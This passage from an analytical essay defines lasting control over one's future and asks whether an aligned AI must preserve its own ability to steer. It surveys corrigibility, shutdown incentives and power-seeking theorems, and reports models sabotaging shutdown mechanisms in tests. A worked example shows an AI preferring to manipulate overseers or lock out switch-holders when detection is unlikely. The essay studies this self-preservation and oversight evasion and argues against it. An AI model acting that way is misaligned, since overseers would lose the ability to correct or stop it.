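*Invariance entropy, quasi-stationary measures and control sets* (2017) gives a version for worlds that move in steps, which applies directly to the parts of the island without chance. The hub and the garden form one control set, as they form one of the ports that Heitzig and colleagues describe. The ledge, the cell and death are each control sets too, because a single state trivially meets the conditions if the agent can stay in it. Colonius and colleagues call a control set "invariant" if, roughly, the agent can't leave it. On the island, only the cell and death are invariant, so invariance in this sense doesn't indicate lasting control.

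In worlds that involve chance, computer scientists use maximal end components. These are the largest groups of states where an agent can be certain to stay and can reach every state in the group with probability 1. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a fast way to find them. The two lottery rooms form a maximal end component because the coin will eventually take the agent to each room, whatever the agent does.

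There doesn't seem to be a standard definition of the states in which an agent has lasting intentional control. We assembled the three definitions below from published parts so that we can compare them.

### Three constructions

- Definition A: the viability kernel of the living states that have at least 1 bit of one-step empowerment.
- Definition B: the largest set in which every state has two actions with different outcomes, both of which surely keep the agent in the set.
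- Definition C: the largest set in which, from every state and for every goal on a stated list, some executable policy surely attains the goal within a time limit without leaving the set.

We can find each of these sets on the island by deletion, in the same way as the viability kernel.

For A, the list starts with the hub, the garden, the ledge and the raft, which are the only living states with at least 1 bit. Every action on the raft leads off the list, so the first round deletes the raft. The agent can stay where it is in the other three states, so they remain on the list.

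For B, the list starts with all nine living states. The first round deletes the cell, both lottery rooms and both wrecks, because all three actions have the same outcome in each. The ledge survives this round because the agent can stay there or climb down into the cell, which was on the list when the round began. The raft survives because its actions lead to the two wrecks, which were also on the list. The second round deletes the ledge and the raft, since only one action from the ledge now leads to a state on the list, and none from the raft does. The hub and the garden form the final set, because from either one the agent can still stay put or go to the other.

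For C, suppose the goals are "be in the hub" and "be in the garden", with a time limit of two steps. Only an agent in the hub or the garden can attain both goals, so the first round deletes the other seven living states. Later rounds delete nothing, so the set is again the hub and the garden.

As before, a longer list never makes any test harder to pass, so all the sets that pass can be combined into one, and deletion finds this largest set. Tsiokos proves the general result for finite worlds and has checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

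Adding states to a control set, by contrast, also adds states that the agent must be able to reach. The hub and garden form one control set and the cell forms another, but the three states together don't form one, because an agent in the cell can't get back to the hub. So a world can have several control sets and none that contains all the others.

Definition C also needs at least two goals that can't hold at once. If the only goal were "be in the cell", an agent in the cell would count as in control, because it would always be where the goal required. Chin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. With two incompatible goals, the agent always has at least one unattained goal, so it has to be able to keep moving within the set.

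### Holding an option and using it

The ledge belongs to the set under definition A but not under B or C, because under A an agent on the ledge can qualify by staying still and keeping its 1.58 bits.

A small change makes A very similar to B. We still require 1 bit of empowerment, but count only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the set. The hub's empowerment then falls from 1.58 bits to 1 because the trapdoor no longer counts, and the garden's also falls to 1 because the raft doesn't either. The ledge's falls to 0.

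Raising A's threshold won't reliably exclude the ledge while keeping the hub and the garden. A threshold of 2 bits over two steps would work until someone fences off the beach. All three places then score 1.58 bits, so the threshold excludes them all.

Definition A still has some merit. An astronaut with fuel for one last engine burn can wait as long as she likes and choose among three orbits, but after the burn she can never steer again. She seems to have some control while she waits. Definition A describes an agent that can hold an option indefinitely, while B describes one that can use its options and still have some afterwards. B is closer to what people usually fear losing, since few people want a freedom they can keep only by never using it.

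But definition B counts any choice, whatever it is about. If the cell has a single lamp that the agent can leave on or off at every step, forever, the cell meets definition B. Under definition C, the lamp makes no difference unless the list of goals includes it.

### Giving up control on purpose

Now suppose we add "be in the cell" to the goals in definition C. The first round again keeps the hub and the garden on the list, because an agent in either can reach all three places within two steps. It removes the cell, because an agent there can't get back to the hub. An agent in the hub or the garden then can't reach the cell without leaving the list, so the second round removes both and the set is empty.

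This result is odd because the agent can still do everything it could do before, and we have only noticed that it can do one more thing. But attaining the extra goal would end the agent's control, so whether to count that goal depends on whether giving up control is a way of exercising it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should usually leave people to run their own lives, but that it shouldn't enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Society should respect the man's choices out of respect for his liberty, and this choice would give up that liberty for good. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require society to let people give up their freedom.

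Robert Nozick takes the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he says a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Someone who agrees with Nozick can say that Mill has protected the man's future freedom by taking away some of his present freedom. If the man understands the contract and still wants it, stopping him means somebody else decides what happens to him.

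Both may be right about different things. An agent in the hub that deliberately drops through the trapdoor gets what it intended, so it is exercising control. But it can't exercise control again afterwards, so the cell can't be part of a set in which control lasts.

Logicians have a notation that makes the difference exact. In *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G φ means that agent a has a strategy that keeps φ true at every later step, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ means that it has one that makes φ true at some point. Consider the formula

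⟨⟨a⟩⟩G (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F hub ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F garden ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F cell).

The formula means that the agent can act so that all three goals always remain attainable. This is true in the hub, where the agent can sit still forever and could set off for any of the three places at any time. It depends on the agent being free to drop its plan of sitting still. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) calls strategies that the agent can drop revocable and contrasts them with irrevocable ones. If the agent had to keep to one strategy forever, the formula would be false everywhere, since no strategy takes it to the cell and later back to the hub. Revocable strategies suit intentional control better, because intentional control includes being able to change goals.

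So the formula avoids the empty set, but it brings back the problem with the ledge. If the goals are "be on the ledge" and "be in the cell", the formula is true on the ledge, because both remain attainable as long as the agent doesn't move.

A better repair is to keep two lists, one of goals that the agent must be able to attain repeatedly and one of goals that it may attain once, at the cost of leaving the set. Definition C uses only the first list. If the hub and the garden are on the first list and the cell is on the second, the set consists of the hub and the garden, and the agent can also choose the cell from either of them. If somebody nails the trapdoor shut, the set stays the same, but the agent can no longer reach the cell, the only goal on its second list. Mill would presumably say that the agent has lost no freedom worth protecting, and Nozick would presumably disagree. The definition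 doesn't have to settle that disagreement, provided the analyst reports both results.

Mill's argument is stronger when the agent is humanity. A man who sells himself into slavery loses only his own freedom, but a generation that irreversibly handed its decisions to an AI system would also take control away from people not yet born, who never agreed to it.

### Being able to change goals

So far, a state on the island describes only where the agent is. It leaves out whether the agent can reset its goals, an ability the agent can lose without moving, as in the hypnotist example.

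Suppose berries grow in the garden, and anyone who eats them wants to be in the garden forever and can never want anything else. An agent that has eaten them is still physically able to walk to the hut. All its physical options are the same, so it still meets definition B.

To capture the change, the analyst has to split each state in two, giving a hub and a garden for an agent that can still revise its goals and another hub and garden for one that can't. For a policy to count as executable, Definition C must also require that the agent could come to adopt the goal behind it. An agent that has eaten the berries can't adopt the goal of being in the hub, so the first round deletes both of its states. Only the hub and garden for the agent that can still revise its goals remain, and eating the berries now leads out of the set, as the trapdoor and the raft do.

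If a person's control depends on acting through an AI system, the state also has to include whether the AI is still pursuing goals compatible with hers. Solé and colleagues note that a partnership between a human and an AI lasts only while their goals and behaviours overlap, and that feedback has to maintain this overlap.

### Not knowing the way back

An agent can also be in a state from which a way back exists without knowing which way it is. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a simple example. A robot can leave its starting point for a new place, knowing for certain that there is a route back but not whether it goes up or left, which are equally likely. The paper treats this trip as unsafe because it counts a trip as safe only if a single return policy would work with high enough probability, averaged over all the worlds the robot thinks it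 might be in.

Definition C requires replacing each state with the set of states that the agent can't rule out. A single policy must then be able to attain the goal whichever of those states is the true one. An agent on the island that might be in any of the ten states has 1,023 possible conditions of knowledge, one for each non-empty subset of those states. The deletion procedure runs on these conditions instead of on the ten states. An agent that wakes up unsure whether it is in the hub or the cell is outside the set that remains after deletion, though it may enter that set by finding out that it is in the hub.

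A group is harder to analyze because its members know different things. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* reports that once agents have limited observations and perfect memory, the general problem of checking what they can bring about is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can answer it correctly in every case. This matters for humanity, whose members see very different parts of the world but still have to coordinate.

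An agent may also be wrong about how much control it has. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on how good its model of the world is. A government could believe it can still switch off an automated system when the switch no longer works. The definitions concern what the agent can actually do, so confirming that control is intact may require testing the switch.

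### How much chance to allow

All three definitions require the agent to stay in the set with certainty, which is too strict for almost any real agent. Suppose a loose plank on the path between the hut and the garden gives each crossing a 1% chance of dropping the agent into the cell. An agent in the hub is then no longer certain to reach the garden, so the set under definition C is empty.

Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, study what they call coverage. A planner has several possible targets and must have a plan for each, like a guard who doesn't know which building an alarm will come from. They compare treating events outside the planner's control as chance with treating them as an opponent's choices. Requiring a plan to succeed "surely" amounts to the second, even when the events are random. Suppose the guard reaches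 a junction where she may be either sent back or let through to the target. If chance decides, she gets through with probability 1 as long as she keeps trying, but an opponent could send her back every time.

But requiring only probability 1, with no time limit, would count the lottery as intentional control. If the goals are "be in room A" and "be in room B", the coin will eventually bring about both. Requiring 99% reliability within a time limit doesn't help much either, because the agent visits the other room within ten steps with a probability of 99.9%. A definition that tolerates chance must therefore also require that the agent could have prevented the outcome. This rules out the lottery, where nothing the agent does changes the odds, but not the hub, where the agent can go to the garden or make sure that it doesn't.

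Definition B has a similar weakness. Suppose one action in the lottery makes the coin land on room A 51% of the time instead of 50%. The agent then has two actions with different outcomes, and both are certain to keep it in the lottery. The lottery therefore meets definition B, even though the agent's one-step empowerment is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The version of B that requires 1 bit from the safe actions excludes the lottery.

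Small risks also add up. If we accept a 1% risk each time the agent crosses the loose plank, it is more likely than not to be in the cell after 69 crossings. The agent would keep its control if it stayed at home instead of using it. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude from a similar example that safety is a property of policies, not states, because it depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as which states it visits.

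This is a serious objection to defining lasting control by a set of states. One answer is to include in each state how much risk the agent may still take. Being in the hub with enough risk allowance for ten more crossings is then a different state from being there with none, and the definitions apply as before. Adding the allowance makes the model bigger, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

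Yin and colleagues grade each state from 0 to 1 instead of drawing a sharp boundary. They simulate many flights that begin and end in steady flight, and base the grade on how densely those safe flights pass through the state. This is useful for warning a pilot early. But the grade isn't the probability that a particular pilot will recover, since a state with only one narrow way out may be safe for a pilot who knows that way out.

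### Losing control for a while

Everybody eventually falls asleep and loses control, so if definition C has a time limit of one hour, no real person is in the set, even when awake. With a limit of a day, a sleeping person can still attain her goals in time, which solves the problem. But we can't deal with every lapse by extending the limit. With a limit of ten years, a woman at the start of a five-year prison sentence would count as never having lost control.

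It is better to record whether the agent is in control now and, separately, whether it can get back, as Sienicki and Sienicki do for humanity. Kittel and colleagues have names for the possibilities, apart from those in which the agent can stay in a desirable region for good. If "desirable" means that the agent is in control, their regions are:

- Eddies: the agent loses control but can regain it over and over again, as with ordinary sleep.
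- Abysses: the agent can regain control only a limited number of times, like a patient with a progressive illness who has a few lucid periods left.
- Trenches: the agent can never regain control, as in the cell.

An observer at a single moment may not be able to distinguish a sleeper, a patient between lucid periods and someone in an irreversible coma. All three have the same influence over what happens in the next minute.

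How control comes back also matters. A sleeper wakes up whatever she does, and someone who has fallen into a pit may climb out by her own efforts, but a prisoner who needs a parole board's consent depends on somebody else. An analyst who treats the board as an opponent will conclude that the prisoner can't recover control, while one who treats it as chance will assign a probability to his recovering it. Neither treatment quite fits a board that follows known rules, because the prisoner's own good behaviour may largely determine its decision.

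A temporary loss of intentional control is sometimes worth accepting. Suppose a woman can either manage a chronic illness for life with exhausting daily treatment or be cured by an operation under general anaesthetic. Kittel and colleagues use the term "lake dilemma" for this kind of choice between staying in a desirable region without interruption and eventually reaching a place where staying in that region takes no effort. If the operation is possible only this month, the dilemma also has a deadline. A strict reading of definition C would be bad advice for her, because it would forbid her to leave the set even briefly and so rule out the operation.

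### Who chooses, and what the calculation costs

Adding goals can only shrink the set of states in which control counts as intact, while a longer time limit, a lower threshold or more tolerance for chance can only enlarge it. A company that wanted to show that its AI system leaves people in control would therefore prefer a short list of easy goals and a generous time limit. This is a good reason not to let the company make these choices alone, and to settle them before anyone sees the results.

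The people whose control is at stake seem to have the best claim to choose. This is fairly simple for one person, although her list has to include more than what she wants today, as the example of the life prisoner showed.

Writing the list of goals is much harder for humanity. If a majority writes it, it may omit goals that only a minority has. If anyone can add a goal, one person can empty the set of states by adding something impossible, such as travelling faster than light, so somebody has to rule on which goals are plausible. One partial solution is to calculate a separate set for each group's goals, so that an unattainable goal empties only that group's set. Another is to include changing the list among the goals that people must be able to attain repeatedly, so that they can correct mistakes in the first version.

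The calculation is practical only for small worlds. Chatterjee and colleagues show that when a model has no chance events and no opponent, the time needed to check coverage grows in proportion to the model's size, including its lists of targets. With an opponent, the time grows with the number of transitions multiplied by the number of targets, and a much faster method would disprove widely believed conjectures in computer science. For a model with ten million transitions and a thousand single-state goals, the check takes roughly ten million operations without an opponent and ten billion with one. Definition C may require repeating this check many times.

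A modern computer can easily perform ten billion operations. The difficulty is the number of states, which doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model. Forty such facts give about a trillion states.

Uncertainty about how the world works makes the problem harder still. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy keeps the chance of getting home above a chosen level, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Under this condition, their simulated robots could safely explore grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, but might avoid some places that were safe.

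Yin and colleagues report that earlier methods could directly handle at most four variables, or six when engineers split the problem into parts. Their own method handles seven for a simulated fighter aircraft, but it is too slow to run in flight, so the aircraft has to look up results computed beforehand.

For a society, an analyst would need to use the same shortcut as for the viability kernel and find a smaller set of states that passes the test. For example, one might try to show that a country with fair elections and a workable way to amend its constitution can always act in a way that keeps both. The logic would be simple, but most of the work would go into showing that elections stay fair and amendments still take effect when AI systems do most of the governing.

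## Must an aligned AI keep its own ability to steer?

Suppose the agent in the hub is an AI system. The hub and the garden now have a fourth action, switching off, which leads to death, and a woman on the island can order the AI to take it. Under definitions B and C, the steering-preserving set contains the hub and the garden. Under definition A, it also contains the ledge. None of these sets includes death, so an AI that must stay in the set has to refuse the order.

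The rule is this strict only if it protects the AI's ability to steer. If it protects the woman's ability instead, she can switch the AI off whenever she likes, provided she can still get around without it. The best argument for protecting her ability is that people build AI systems to serve people's ends, so what an AI needs to keep depends on what people need from it.

The rule could also protect the woman and the AI as a single agent. This makes most sense when neither can do much alone. If she can't walk and a robot carries her, it's hard to say which of them can reach the garden. But then switching off the robot would take the pair out of the set, unless someone could replace it. So the rule would forbid her to switch off a robot that no one could replace, even if it had become dangerous.

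The harder dispute is over whether an AI should keep its own ability to steer for good.

### What an AI needs in order to help

An AI with no executable policies can't carry out anyone's aims. If it has fallen into the cell, it can't water the garden when the woman asks, however well it understands her. Correcting its own mistakes also requires abilities. An AI that has left the tap running can turn it off only if it can notice the flood, get back to the garden and reach the tap.

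Even obeying a shutdown order takes some ability to steer. A robot carrying someone across a river should get her to the bank before it switches itself off, because stopping in midstream could drown her.

This is a strong argument for keeping some abilities for a time. It doesn't show that an AI must keep them forever, or against the wishes of the people it works for.

### From self-maintenance to care

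A more ambitious argument is that an AI with a future of its own to protect may come to protect other people's. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* reaches this conclusion in roughly six steps:

1. The agent is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and even the policy it follows.
2. Some damage is final, and the agent drifts towards states from which it can't recover unless it keeps working to avoid them.
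3. It therefore needs a drive to maintain itself.
4. Over a long life in an unpredictable world, the best way to do this is to keep as much influence over the future as possible, which the paper measures by empowerment.
5. Other agents can open up or close off its options, so it gains by keeping its partners able to act.
6. No fixed line separates the agent from its surroundings, so it may start to treat partners it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself.

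In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether self-maintenance is enough to make an agent help. Their simplest world has two agents, and only one, the feeder, can reach food. At each step, the feeder either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and only food restores it. The world resets if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The feeder learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", a number that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

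Yoshida and Man compared four feeders:

- Selfish: its drive depends only on its own energy.
- Observing: it can also see its partner's energy, but its drive is the same.
- Coupled: it can't see its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counts towards its own.
- Coupled and observing: it has both features.

The selfish feeder rarely passed any food, and training didn't help the pair survive longer. The observing feeder did no better. Both coupled feeders kept the pair alive for long periods. The one that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often, to be safe, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when that energy was low.

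The same pattern appeared in two worlds where the agents could move around. In one, either agent could have an accident and then need the other to feed it, so each had something to gain from a healthy partner. The agents still helped only when their drives were coupled.

This counts against the step from self-maintenance to care, because the care came from a weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man wrote into the drive. The embodiment paper cites their result as support, and it does support the narrower claim that an agent can care for others by including them in what it regulates. The paper also cites an agent that gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more, but that agent already took the pet's states into account.

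A defender can answer that the argument doesn't cover these feeders, because they reduced a drive instead of maximising empowerment, and their reward formula had no separate penalty for the world ending. An agent that stood to lose more might have learned to feed its partner, since the world ended for both if the partner starved. But it would be doing so for its own benefit, and would have no reason to continue once it could manage alone. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about states that no longer need their citizens.

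The idea that an agent's self can expand has a different problem. If an AI looks after whatever it can predict and coordinate with, the easiest person to include in its self is one who never does anything unexpected. The woman whose wishes the hypnotist chose each night would be easier to include than a woman who argued back.

The embodiment paper acknowledges that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. It also expects such agents to be wary of irreversible actions. But the paper treats entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible from the agent's point of view, even if someone else could repair it. The same caution that might stop an AI from draining a lake would therefore give it an even stronger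 reason not to switch itself off.

If coupling an AI to people's needs is enough to make it help them, it's unclear why the AI must also have a life of its own to protect. A designer could perhaps couple it only to people's needs. Yoshida and Man didn't test a feeder that was indifferent to its own needs. It might neglect itself until it could no longer feed anyone. If so, it would have to learn to eat in order to keep helping, and would look after itself only as far as its work required.

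### Accepting correction

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start from the need to correct an AI that its designers got wrong. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' efforts to correct it, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed.

"Corrigibility" mainly studies a shutdown button. It looks for a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that makes the AI shut down safely when someone presses the button. The AI must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any new subsystems it builds must shut down too.

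One approach is to make the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an AI with two utility functions and a switch that changes which one it follows. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use.

Suppose the AI in the hub expects 10 points from tending the garden and none after shutdown. A simple way to make it indifferent to shutdown is to give it points if someone presses the button. If it gets 9 points, it still gains by blocking the button, and if it gets 11, it gains by getting somebody to press it. With exactly 10, the press makes no difference to its score, but neither does a broken button, so the AI has no reason to maintain or repair it.

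Soares and colleagues reported in 2015 that nobody had yet shown any proposal to meet all their requirements.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, consider an AI that seeks its own shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. One worry, which they credit to Soares and colleagues, is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, and point out that an AI with access to its own off-button could simply press it.

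A corrigible AI gives up its lasting ability to steer its future when its creators tell it to, while a shutdown-seeking AI would do so at the first opportunity. If either design is safe, an AI can be aligned without keeping that ability.

### Placing no value on continuing

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, objects that corrigibility leaves the AI's interest in surviving where it was and only asks the AI to defer. Mao would rather build an AI without that interest. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the AI is running. The AI is existentially indifferent if

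U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

for every such pair, where U is how much the AI values a state and G is how far that state achieves its goal. The AI's existence then has no value to it beyond its usefulness.

This is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an AI values nothing except a well-kept garden, so that U and G are the same. It meets the definition perfectly but will still avoid shutdown as long as the garden does better with it than without it. Mao accepts this, and one of the paper's examples is an AI that preserves human knowledge and makes way for a better successor but may resist an unjustified shutdown.

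Mao therefore adds a constraint that stops the AI from using its own continued existence as a variable in its plans. But a capable planner might reintroduce the variable under another name, such as "task continuity". Mao calls this an open problem and suggests that the constraint may have to cover anything that varies with whether the AI is running. This broader constraint would cover battery charge, so the AI might be unable to plan to recharge before a long job. That would make it less useful, although it would be safer to switch off.

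Mao also scored 600 texts by six language models for signs of attachment to their own future and goals. Training a model on 500 synthetic examples shifted its writing in the intended direction, which shows that a model can learn to write as if it were indifferent to its future and goals. As Mao recognises, the model might only have learned to hide a wish to continue, and the texts alone can't rule that out.

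### Why an unfinished goal is a reason to avoid an override

The gardening AI avoids shutdown because its work isn't finished. Clark generalises this to any goal that requires the AI to keep running for a while, provided the AI treats the goal as settled. Such an AI doesn't expect people who override it to teach it anything about its goal or catch its mistakes.

Suppose the AI would achieve X if nobody interfered. If people overrule it with probability v, at an average loss of L, it can expect only

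X − vL.

A lower v is then better for the goal, whatever the goal is. This gives the AI an incentive but doesn't settle what it will do. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing people, and removing their power to intervene. Compared with complying, any other response is worth

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − vL),

where q is the chance that it works, Δ is what it recovers if it does, c is its cost, p is the chance that it provokes an intervention, and d′ is the loss from that intervention.

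Suppose, for illustration, that X is 100, v is 10% and L is 80, so the threat of an override lowers the AI's expected value by 8. A campaign to make people less watchful uses up 1 and has a 50% chance of recovering 6. If it provokes an intervention, the AI loses 90, which is 82 more than the 8 it already expected to lose. With a 10% chance of provoking one, R is 3 − 1 − 8.2 = −6.2, and the AI does better to comply. With a 1% chance, R is 3 − 1 − 0.82 = 1.18, and the AI does better to run the campaign. The same AI may therefore comply or manipulate, depending on how likely people are to notice.

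Removing people altogether can leave the AI worse off because they also supply electricity, hardware and repairs. If losing those supplies set the AI back by more than 8, removing people would be a net loss even if it was certain to succeed. Clark warns that this gives little protection to the few people who control the off-switch, since the AI could lock them out and still get supplies from everyone else.

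A benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive either. An AI that wants people to flourish would defeat its goal by killing them, but it might still make sure they never overrule it. On Clark's account, the goal discourages this only if the AI also values people's informed control, widely or strongly enough to outweigh the gain.

The argument's weakest premise is that the AI has a settled goal. An AI that expects people to catch some of its mistakes benefits from their veto and may want them to keep it. Clark says researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in practice. He also sets aside agents with incomplete preferences, which Thornley has proposed building as a solution to the shutdown problem.

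Clark's argument still makes it risky to require an AI to keep its own ability to steer. That requirement is a goal that takes time and has no end date, so the AI can never finish it and safely stop.

### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

Turner and colleagues approach the problem by asking how many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Their theorem on this makes several assumptions:

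- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters.
- Of two groups of possible long-run outcomes, one contains a copy of the other, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options.

By the theorem, the larger group then contains an optimal outcome at least as often as the smaller one, counting all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. This is what "tend to" means in the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

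A far-sighted agent in the hub can settle in the hub, the garden, the cell or death. If a reward function makes death the best of the four, swapping the rewards for death and the garden makes the garden best. The same swap works with the hub and the cell, so if no two rewards are equal, death is best under exactly a quarter of the ways to assign those rewards to the four places. The agent should avoid shutdown under the other three quarters. The garden is also best under only a quarter, but the agent can visit the garden and leave, whereas it can't leave death.

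Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind, if physically able, would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that this falls well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent that avoids shutdown may have no interest in ruling anyone. Power in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an agent that values shutdown most could even seek power by shutting itself down.

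Thorstad also objects to the counting, because designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would make helping the wrong choice, but that gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to do anything except help.

His best example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. Suppose the AI's off-switch led to ten such states. The raft would still lead to death, so the agent could settle in fourteen places from the hub. One of the ten dream states would be best under 10/14, or about 71%, of the reassignments, so by the same counting most goals favour switching off. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy way to make AI systems switch off. If they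 reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as roughly the same, counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. The lamps in the cell raised a similar problem for POWER.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the point about designers by acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Clark offers a stronger reply, though he addresses it to a related criticism by Gallow. He argues that any settled goal that needs the agent to keep running does worse if someone stops the agent, so his argument doesn't rely on counting goals. That avoids Dreamland, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is or how many real systems have it. Mao cites tests from 2025 in which several leading AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

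### Three ways to permit shutdown

The simplest fix is to protect only people's ability to steer. The woman can walk between the hub and the garden by herself, so she stays in her own steering-preserving set after the AI switches off, and the AI may obey her.

This fails if she depends on the AI. Suppose a drawbridge separates the hub from the garden, and only the AI can lower it. With the AI off, she can't go back and forth between them, so definition C puts her outside the set. The rule then forbids the AI to switch off when she tells it to, in order to protect her freedom. Heitzig and Potham's robot reasons similarly when it disables its destroy button.

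One answer is to add "the AI is off" to the goals that she may attain once, even though doing so means leaving the set. The AI then couldn't abandon her on its own initiative but could switch off when she told it to. This works for one person, but if a thousand people use the bridge and one of them orders the AI to switch off, the other 999 can't cross either.

Another repair requires the AI to stay in the set until an authorized person orders it out, but this exception applies only once an order arrives. Suppose the AI can hear the woman from the hub but not from the garden. It can stay in the garden forever without breaking the rule, because the garden is in the set and no order has reached it. The exception therefore needs the other conditions of corrigibility, including that the AI has no incentive to prevent the order.

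It also needs a way to tell which orders count. Soares and colleagues refer to the AI's creators. That standard is clear when a laboratory tests its own system, and it excludes a thief who has stolen the password. But creators can be mistaken or malicious, and Mao points out that full corrigibility makes safety depend on the integrity of whoever is in charge.

Clark adds that the people who can stop an AI, such as its operators and regulators, are a small fraction of those it affects. He draws on two theories of political authority. Joseph Raz judges an authority's legitimacy by whether it serves the reasons of the people under it. By that standard, a company that switched off a hospital's AI to save money might be giving an illegitimate order. Philip Pettit holds that a person subject to someone's arbitrary power is unfree even if that power is never used. That would count against letting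 the company switch off the AI at will, however well the company behaved.

An AI that applied either theory for itself could decide that any inconvenient order was illegitimate. A safer test would depend on who gave the order and how, which the AI can check without judging whether the order is wise. For example, the AI might accept any shutdown order signed by two of three named officials. It would then also obey a foolish order if two of them had signed it. This is easier to accept for shutdown than for new instructions, since people can often restart an AI that has stopped, but stopping in the middle of an operation could still be disastrous.

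The AI might also influence the officials. Clark distinguishes trust, where people leave the switch alone because they have an accurate view of the AI's conduct, from capture, where they leave it alone because the AI has shaped what they see. To tell them apart, he asks whether the AI would gain anything by controlling people's information separately from its conduct. Trust and capture can look the same to the officials, and once an AI becomes too capable for them to evaluate, they can no longer give it informed trust.

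The remaining repair requires the AI to keep only the abilities it needs for a delegated task. If the woman asks the AI to water the garden and come back, it must be able to reach the garden, work the tap and return. Once it is back in the hub, the requirement ends and it can switch off. This seems the best starting point because it fits the reason for wanting AI systems to have abilities at all, and because the requirement is temporary.

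It doesn't settle what happens if she changes her mind halfway. While the AI is in the garden, the task still requires it to be able to get back, so it can't switch off unless her order also cancels the task. That again raises the question of whose orders count.

Many tasks also have no natural end. Keeping a city supplied with electricity takes sensors, spare parts, repair crews and early warning of anything that might interrupt the supply, including a plan to switch off the AI. The AI then needs almost as many abilities as if it had to keep its ability to steer forever, so it again has Clark's incentive. Designers could divide the work into short tasks that people have to renew. Mao suggests something similar for training, where an AI would earn rewards only within separate episodes and so gain nothing from being present in later ones. But if people forget to renew the task, or can't agree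 to, the city needs some other way to maintain its electricity supply.
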